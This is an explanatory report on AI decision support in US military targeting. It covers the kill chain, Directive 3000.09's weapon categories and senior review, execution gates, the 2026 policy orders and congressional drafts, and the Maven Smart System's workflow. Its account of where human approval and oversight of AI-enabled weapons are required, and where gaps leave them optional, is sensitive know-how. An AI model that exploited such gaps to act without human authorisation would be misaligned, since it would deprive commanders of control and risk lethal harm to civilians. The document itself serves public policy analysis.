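# AI decision support in defence and who governs the execution of its decisions

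## What is the difference between AI that advises, AI that acts and software that grants permission?

Decision-support systems are programs that gather information, rank it or recommend something, and leave the decision to a person. Armed forces have used computers in this way since the Cold War. With machine learning, these programs can also pick out vehicles in drone video, suggest targets, and draft a *course of action*, which is a candidate plan that sets out which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Engineers also use machine learning in weapons that can find and attack a target by themselves. A third, less familiar kind of software checks an action that a person or another program has proposed, and permits or blocks it.

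The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, is responsible for most of this work in the United States. The executive branch has also called it the Department of War since September 2025. The department's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to do research that may not produce anything the armed services can use. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) develops and tests technology for the Air Force and the Space Force, using its own scientists and contractors.

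### The kill chain

The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now uses the six steps as a procedure for targets that turn up outside the day's planned strikes.

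Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck parked under trees, and the truck might be a mobile missile launcher. The doctrine describes the work of people and sensors, so the software in this example is illustrative and does not represent any one fielded system.

In the *find* step, a program trained to recognise vehicles marks the truck. Commanders have already set the target priorities, and their staffs have decided where the sensors look. An analyst then decides how to handle the detection. The Department of Defense's (2018) joint targeting doctrine, the last publicly available edition, lists the options: pursue the truck at once, hand it to the slower planning cycle, keep watching, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list.

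The *fix* step establishes what the truck is and exactly where it is. Software can compare the picture with radar data or intercepted signals and calculate coordinates. A person still has to accept the result as positive identification, and someone in the air operations centre may have to reassign a second drone from another task to get that identification. The step also produces an estimate of how long the truck will remain vulnerable, which sets the time limit for the remaining steps.

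Software is well suited to *tracking* an object from frame to frame because the work is repetitive. But if a truck drives under a bridge and two trucks come out, the track is lost, and the team has to fix the target again or even find it again. A person has to decide whether the truck on the screen is still the one somebody identified.

The decision to attack is made in the step confusingly named *target*. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law and the commander's orders. They estimate the harm to bystanders, compare the available aircraft and munitions, and put options to whoever holds the authority to engage, who then approves or rejects the engagement. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps, which makes it an obvious place for decision support. A program can model the blast, sort the aircraft by fuel and distance, and recommend one.

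In the *engage* step, the order goes to the operator of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it, and staff confirm again that the truck is hostile. Guidance software may then steer the missile. In the *assess* step, a program can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person decides whether to strike again. Under the Department of Defense's joint doctrine, an initial assessment does not normally justify a recommendation to attack again, except after a confirmed miss.

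These steps can overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher may find and fix it almost at once, and the joint doctrine covers cases where a single aircraft takes a target through the whole chain with a much shorter approval. So people were under pressure to decide quickly well before anyone added AI.

Rules of engagement and the law of war both govern the decision to attack. *Rules of engagement* are orders on when, where and against whom forces may fight. They reflect national policy and the needs of the mission as well as law, and they can be stricter than the law. The law of war sets two tests. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian property, such as a launcher from a fuel tanker, and to aim only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with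 the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help with both tests, but it can do less for proportionality because no formula determines how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given military advantage. An estimate of collateral damage is a forecast, and under the joint doctrine it only informs the commander's judgment.

### Three categories of weapon

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous weapon*, after someone has switched it on, can choose its own targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed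 to let an operator halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive's glossary defines this last category as a subset of autonomous weapons, though people often picture it as a midpoint between the other two.

If an officer designates a truck and a missile homes in on it unaided, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the officer sends a drone to patrol a valley and attack any launcher it recognises, the drone is autonomous. If the officer also has a screen and an abort button, the drone is operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator chooses the target.

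Most public debate uses a different vocabulary. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to stop it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (published in the law and policy journal Just Security, July 2026) roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in" and operator-supervised ones to "on", which leaves "out" for unsupervised autonomous weapons. This works as a first approximation but is inaccurate in several places.

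Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to hit its members. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft had seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, the directive does not settle whether a person selected those targets. A person chose the formation but did not approve each action the drones took.

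The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on how a force uses it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone, as used, semi-autonomous. By contrast, Just Security considers the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The glossary describes semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to engage, so nobody can tell the category from the hardware alone.

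Official usage of the loop terms has drifted as well. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the text, and their story, syndicated by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a description of current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine anticipates a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. Because initiating an action is different from approving it, this could describe a program that marks a truck on video and leaves a person to approve every later step, or a drone that fires first and reports afterwards. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions count as critical.

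The directive's largest gap is decision support. It covers only weapon systems, so a program that recommends striking the truck has no category. An officer who approves every item on a machine-generated target list counts as "in the loop", and the missile the officer fires counts as semi-autonomous, but neither label shows how much of the choosing the software did. It is also unclear how the directive would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. A White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early October, so this section uses the 2023 definitions.

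### Who proposes, who authorises, who carries out

Much of the confusion clears up if one asks separately who proposed the action, who authorised it, and who or what carried it out. The answers can vary independently, as a few cases show.

| Case | Proposes | Authorises | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks the launcher first on a list and an aircrew strikes it | Software | Commander | Aircrew |
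| A missile homes in on a launcher that an analyst found | Analyst | Commander | Missile |
| A drone patrols a valley and attacks any launcher it recognises | Drone | Commander, in advance and for a whole class of targets | Drone |
| A ship fires on an incoming missile under rules its crew entered earlier | Combat system | Commander and crew, in advance | Combat system |

AI that advises proposes actions. AI that acts carries them out, and often proposes them too. When a patrolling drone picks a truck to attack, it acts on authority that a commander gave earlier, in general terms, without having seen that truck. People tend to describe this as a machine "deciding to kill", and in one sense it does, since it picks the truck. Whether the commander's general authority is good enough is disputed, and "in the loop or out of it" is a poor way to describe that dispute.

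*Governed execution* is a design in which an AI system may propose an action but a separate authority decides whether it goes ahead. An *execution gate* checks the proposed action and permits it, blocks it or refers it to someone. The authority can be a person who approves each proposal, which is the simplest form, or software that enforces limits people set earlier. For the launcher, these limits might be a box on the map, an expiry time, a list of permitted target types and a minimum distance from any building on the no-strike list. The gate lets through a strike that meets all of them and stops anything else or passes it to an officer.

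Commanders have long made a similar arrangement with people. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, an operations centre may give an aircrew engagement authority, along with criteria that the situation must meet before the crew releases a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive applies a related idea to machines. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and if they cannot, they must break off or request operator input. However, the directive does not require a separate gate. A weapon whose targeting software enforces its own limits could meet the directive's time and area requirement without the separation that defines governed execution.

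A person reviewing proposals can notice what nobody foresaw, such as a school bus pulling up beside the truck, but is slow, gets tired, and may approve whatever the machine puts forward. Software checks every proposal at the same speed and in the same way, but only against the conditions someone wrote down. It also depends on its inputs. If the recognition program has labelled a fuel tanker as a launcher, a gate that tests for "launcher" will let the strike through, provided the box, the clock and the list are also satisfied. A software permit therefore means that a proposal fell within limits people set, but it cannot by itself show that the strike was lawful or wise.

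### An old arrangement: Aegis and Patriot

Machines have carried out engagements for decades under rules that people set in advance, most visibly in air defence. The US Navy built Aegis, a combat system for warships, to protect aircraft carriers and their escorts from Soviet anti-ship missiles. In an interview for the *Maritime Security Dialogue* at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan described the threat as large raids arriving almost simultaneously. According to an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, better radar had given ships more time to react, but crews used up that time evaluating, displaying and passing on data by hand.

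The Navy's Aegis combat system was at sea off Lebanon by 1983. According to NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining Navy ships, radar detects a threat, computers merge the sensor data into a single track, and operators select a weapon, all within seconds. Crews can also let the system do more of this automatically. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for the contents of ship combat-system manuals, refers to people inserting "doctrine" into a combat system, which means rules that adjust and select its automated reactions to threats. In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires on tracks that match such rules unless the crew intervenes. The Army's Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, also has an automatic mode.

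Aegis and Patriot show that a force can accept machine execution when people write the rules in advance and seconds matter. An anti-ship missile closing on a warship at supersonic speed resembles few other things, and waiting for a second opinion may mean losing the ship. The two systems are weaker evidence for machine execution of a strike on the truck, because a launcher under trees resembles many trucks and there is often time to look again. The Department of Defense's directive makes a similar distinction. It exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, but only if they engage equipment rather than people.

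## What do United States rules require of people before force is used?

The United States places duties on the people who design, test, approve and use weapons that choose their own targets, but it has no rule that a person must approve each strike. It does not ban such weapons, despite news reports to the contrary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Most of the duties are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy behind the three weapon categories described above. The directive is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The law of war and the rules of engagement also apply, as they do to any other weapon.

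Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive in November 2012. Its purpose, as FAS reported at the time, was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The current edition defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, rather than eliminating them, while still carrying out the mission.

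Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current edition, which took effect on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news item, reported that the core had not changed, and Breaking Defense, a trade publication, quoted a description of the new text as "not a major policy change". The 2023 edition set up a working group to support the approval process and tied the use of AI in weapons to ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The 2012 edition defined an autonomous weapon as one that needed no further intervention by a "human operator", and the 2023 definition says only "operator". But the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a second computer cannot fill the role.

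### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called it a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Research Service adds that human judgment means people are involved in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

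A commander can meet this standard by sending a drone to attack any launcher it recognises in a valley, without ever seeing the launchers. The drone must have the approvals described below, and the commander must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement for a particular operation may require a person to approve every strike, but that requirement would come from the operation's orders, and a later order could drop it. When a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, the official is describing how the department says it operates, which the directive does not require.

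The standard is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. That is fair, since a ship's crew with a missile seconds away cannot deliberate like a staff planning tomorrow's strikes. But an outsider would struggle to name an act that clearly breaches the standard. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an article for the Arms Control Association, makes the same complaint about the missing definition.

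Some of the directive's other duties are easier for an inspector to check than its "appropriate" standard. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform, which the system will perform, and the system's status. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and in how to use it with judgment.

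### Testing before and after fielding

Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. A recognition program that takes a year to correct would be dangerous in the field if an enemy started hiding launchers under a new kind of netting or disguising fuel tankers as launchers.

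After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, changes need further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. If a change gives the system a new operating state, testers have to characterise how it behaves in that state. A change to the way it moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as covering changes made by machine learning. On that reading, the Pentagon would have to retest a weapon that retrained itself on data from its missions before using it again.

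These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to every purchasing route, including the faster ones. Lawyers must also review each weapon for consistency with domestic and international law. Much of the oversight falls to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for operational testing and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The requirements would stay the same, but far fewer people would be available to check that they had been met.

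### Senior review, and three weapons that might need it

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt uses need *senior review*, which means approval by three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental.

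At the development stage, the officials judge a design and a set of plans. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify that tests have shown engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, that operators have adequate training, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon.

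The directive includes a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs this review. It comes down to four questions, and a "yes" to any of them spares the weapon:

- Does an earlier approval cover it, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Does it defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attack, with an operator supervising, by engaging equipment?
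- Does it defend drones or uncrewed vessels, with an operator supervising, by engaging equipment?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment?

A guided missile that homes in on a truck an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. The directive also counts missiles whose seekers find the target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew fires the missile. If the manufacturer adds a mode in which the missile searches an area and picks a truck itself, the exemption from senior review no longer applies, even if the crew hardly ever uses that mode.

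A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It is exempt if an operator can halt it, because the ship has a crew, the attack is sudden and the target is equipment. The exemption covers only this use of the gun, so a commander would need specific approval before using its automatic mode against people. If the gun were mounted on an uncrewed ship, the question about drones and uncrewed vessels would apply instead. That question is looser because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. Read literally, it could exempt an armed drone that escorts other drones and attacks enemy equipment to protect them, as long as an operator supervises.

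The drone that hunts launchers in a valley qualifies for no exemption because it selects its own targets, attacks instead of defending, and uses lethal force. Giving the operator an abort button would not exempt it, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The drone therefore needs both approvals, and a later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings may need them again. If the officials approve it, a commander can send it out without anyone approving each target.

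A manufacturer can avoid the review by making the drone wait for an operator to select each target, which makes it semi-autonomous. That drone could still carry nearly the same software as one that needs review. The directive therefore prohibits commanders from using or modifying a weapon outside its exemption without approval. This relies on commanders knowing and obeying the rule, perhaps during a battle in which jamming has just cut the link to the operator.

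### The waiver and the exclusions

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary can waive only the senior review and its guidelines. The testing duties and the human-judgment standard are in other parts of the directive and remain in force, but under a waiver three senior officials no longer have to verify before fielding that anyone has met them.

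The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire. Excluding hand-guided munitions is easy to defend, because the operator chooses where they go. Excluding unarmed platforms has larger consequences, because a surveillance drone that mislabels a fuel tanker can lead to a strike. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover stand-alone targeting software.

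### Has any weapon been through the review?

Very little is public about lethal autonomous weapons in the United States or their senior review. In 2019 the public position was that no weapon had yet needed that review, but this is seven years old and not reliable evidence of the position today. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons. Just Security found no report that American forces had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, and no direct denial from the Pentagon.

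The closest thing to a denial came in June 2026, when a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story syndicated by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This statement does not cover autonomous weapons that use nothing the Pentagon would call AI, like the radar-hunting drones of the 1990s. It also does not rule out a weapon that has passed the first review and is in development but has not struck anything.

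Members of Congress may know more, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the secretary of defense to send the defence committees a comprehensive annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The orders of 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the context in which people apply Directive 3000.09. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order did not replace the directive, but "lawful" is a less demanding standard than "consistent with the directive", since an officer who skipped a senior review might breach Pentagon policy without breaking any law.

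On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also replaced the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI and includes clauses meant to stop suppliers from switching off systems that the armed forces depend on.

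The memorandum gives few instructions about what the new directive should contain. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Commanders remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within Americans' constitutional and privacy protections. The memorandum does not mention human judgment. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a person on the loop could do without approving anything beforehand. If the Pentagon built the new directive around that definition, the human role could shrink considerably without anyone deleting the old standard.

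A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to warn Hegseth that a rapid update would endanger American troops and allies. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. His office listed six questions to be answered by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American forces by mistake.

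No updated directive appears to have been made public by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. An unpublished update may exist, since the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, and the June memorandum provided for a classified annex. The 2023 edition remains the latest public edition.

The revised doctrine makes the delay more awkward. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, it warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines. The doctrine does not supply those guidelines, and the revised directive would be an obvious place for them.

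### What Congress has required, and what it may yet require

So far Congress has mainly required that it be kept informed. Under the authorisation act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a deputy secretary can no longer lawfully waive senior review without Congress being told. These laws do not let the committees veto a waiver or a change to the directive, but they give members a chance to object, hold hearings or withhold money.

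In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 authorisation bill. According to Liang, the draft would turn the existing review process into law. Autonomous systems would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

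The supervision clause could matter most. Under the present directive, only weapons in the operator-supervised category must let an operator halt an engagement. If every autonomous weapon had to allow for supervision and intervention, the Pentagon could probably not field a drone built to keep hunting for targets after jamming has cut its radio link, an ability that is one of the main military reasons for wanting such a drone. Much would depend on the final wording and on how Pentagon lawyers read it. The draft still allows for autonomous weapons. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve each strike, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Pentagon has itself been planning.

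The House Armed Services Committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to the department. The full House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget, which had little to do with autonomous weapons.

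Committee staff started negotiating a compromise in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, does not include autonomous weapons among the major issues still open in mid-November. The negotiators may have agreed on the Senate's provisions or dropped them, or the lawyers may have thought other issues mattered more to their clients. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that committee leaders were still working on the text after Thanksgiving, so the provisions were still proposals in early December 2026. They came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose party takes control of both chambers in January, so the idea would probably survive even if this bill did not.

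### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

All these rules depend on the term "weapon system". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper written after the June memorandum, argues that the Pentagon applies the term to the wrong object. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, but people who use the definition still picture a drone or a missile. According to the paper, the more important choices in modern war happen in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

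The reasoning is sound, though limited, and the Pentagon already accepts part of it. The directive has an exemption that fits Aegis, a combat system that includes computers and radar as well as missiles. That exemption would be pointless if only the missile counted as the weapon system. If a program sends a firing order straight to a drone, there is a strong case that the program is already part of the weapon system.

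A program that puts the truck at the top of a list for an officer to approve is a harder case. CSIS's proposed definition does not cover it, because a person intervenes before anyone fires. Yet the paper also makes the far broader claim that, with this definition, the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the list-making program and arguably the software that schedules the tanker aircraft. The paper does not make clear which scope CSIS intends. The difference matters because most of the targeting software that CSIS expects to act alone "soon" still works through people.

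Just Security is more cautious, arguing that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. It asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents that plan and carry out actions belong. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Just Security also expects that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, and that this will strain a policy written around weapon systems.

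The directive already treats software that cues targets to an operator, who then selects them, as semi-autonomous when it forms part of a weapon. If the Pentagon treated stand-alone targeting software the same way, most of it would probably still avoid senior review. But its developers would have to test it against an enemy who is trying to fool it, retest it after significant changes, and give its users training and a screen they can understand. These are modest demands for a program whose mistakes can kill people, and they are a better argument for widening the directive than the claim that software is the real weapon. Widening it would cause delays, particularly for software that changes every few weeks, and the Pentagon would need to draw the boundary tightly enough to exclude tanker-scheduling software.

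## How does the US military use AI decision support in operations?

The US military's best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets and the weapons to hit them. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, develops it for the Pentagon. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as transport. Pentagon policy leaves it unclear whether software like this is part of a weapon. Most of what the public knows about Maven comes from demonstrations, speeches and press statements, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how staff use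 it in real operations.

### From sensor to strike

To help staff judge whether the truck under the trees is a missile launcher, Maven first has to bring in the drone's video and any other data that might be relevant. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024. The paper draws on unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Such a system can use satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, often in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, but they suggest that merging the feeds may help staff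 as much as the AI does.

Computer-vision models, programs trained on labelled images, then search the pictures for objects of interest. A yellow box appears around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. A quick check may not catch a mistake, such as a fuel tanker marked as a launcher.

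Next, someone nominates the truck as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step publicly in March 2026. With three mouse clicks, he turned an object on the map into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the truck. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one.

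Once someone with authority has approved the strike, a user can order it from the same screen and watch the result through surveillance feeds. Stanley said that staff used to need eight or nine systems for all this and moved detections between them by hand. Replacing those systems saves time and leaves fewer chances to mistype a coordinate. But each handover may also have given another person a reason to look at the truck, so a staff that removes the handovers has to decide when else a second person will check the target.

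### Which steps need a person?

No public account of Maven appears to list the confirmations that the software itself enforces. Doctrine, official statements and the demonstrations provide partial information about them.

| Step | What a person does | Required or a configuration choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Data in and detection | Chooses which data to display; the models label objects unaided | Configuration choice |
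| Validation of labels | Accepts or corrects each label | Analysts' responsibility, according to CSIS; it is not public whether the software stops without it |
| Nomination | Selects the object as a target | Palantir says that people are responsible for this |
| Pairing with a weapon | Picks from a ranked list | A person picked in the demonstrations; no public rule requires it |
| Approval | Approves or rejects the engagement | Published doctrine requires it, and officials say it always happens |
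| Tasking | Orders the strike | A person gave the order in the demonstrations; units can choose to automate the message that carries it |
| Damage assessment | Judges the result and whether to strike again | Published doctrine leaves this to people |

The published edition of the doctrine dates from 2018 and has been superseded, and Directive 3000.09 does not require the approval step. That step therefore depends on orders that commanders can change.

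Users of systems like Maven can design their own workflows, with the steps in sequence or in parallel, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain in *Beyond Targeting* (2026). A staff could check the no-strike list before looking for an aircraft, or do both at once. Doing both at once is faster, but an aircraft may be ready before a lawyer has finished reviewing, which puts pressure on the lawyer. Outsiders cannot tell how most units have arranged these steps.

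### From drone video to a budget line

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance footage, because its drones filmed more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main supplier. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the detection models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that users see.

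The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, first tested the Maven platform in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the test did not go especially well. But by 2022, the corps had made Maven a central part of its targeting. American forces also used it during the 2021 airlift from Kabul and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware.

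Funding grew more slowly at first. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially to cover five combatant commands. GovConWire's *Palantir Receives 100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* reported a further five-year contract that September. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the first contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A ceiling is the most the department may spend, so these figures give little indication of what it has paid. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, which exceeds that entire ceiling. CSIS gives a figure of $2.3 billion, but this also covers the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform.

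Maven's user numbers are hard to compare. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer told a House committee that the system had "tens of thousands" of users. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the government, put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, this was four times the figure for March 2024, which would have been about 5,000. Both accounts of 2024 can be right only if they counted different things, such as accounts and active users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The official linked the increase to the war with Iran. He did not say how often these people use the system, and some may open it only to read a map.

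On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg sent military leaders a memo ordering the department to make the Maven Smart System a *program of record* by the end of September. A program of record is a formal acquisition programme with its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg moved oversight from NGA to Stanley's office and made the Army responsible for future contracts. The status was not entirely new. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that Palantir had announced in 2024 that Project Maven became a program of record at NGA in 2023. The memo covered the platform and its place in the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.

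Feinberg also promised that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. Directive 3000.09 does not cover stand-alone targeting software, so acquisition rules may be the more practical way to get Maven tested. Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the status mainly means that the services should start handling training and maintenance. She worried that the status might also stifle a system that had grown quickly because it had so little structure. The U.S. Army ran a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026, and the official leading the plan said that Maven was reaching units so fast that training had to catch up.

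There is no public confirmation that the change took effect by the end of September. In early August a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating its "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The memo allowed officials to adjust the timetable if a step would interfere with delivering the software to users, so a delay would not have breached it. The Pentagon may also have made the change without announcing it. It has since renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office but said existing programmes would continue, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported.

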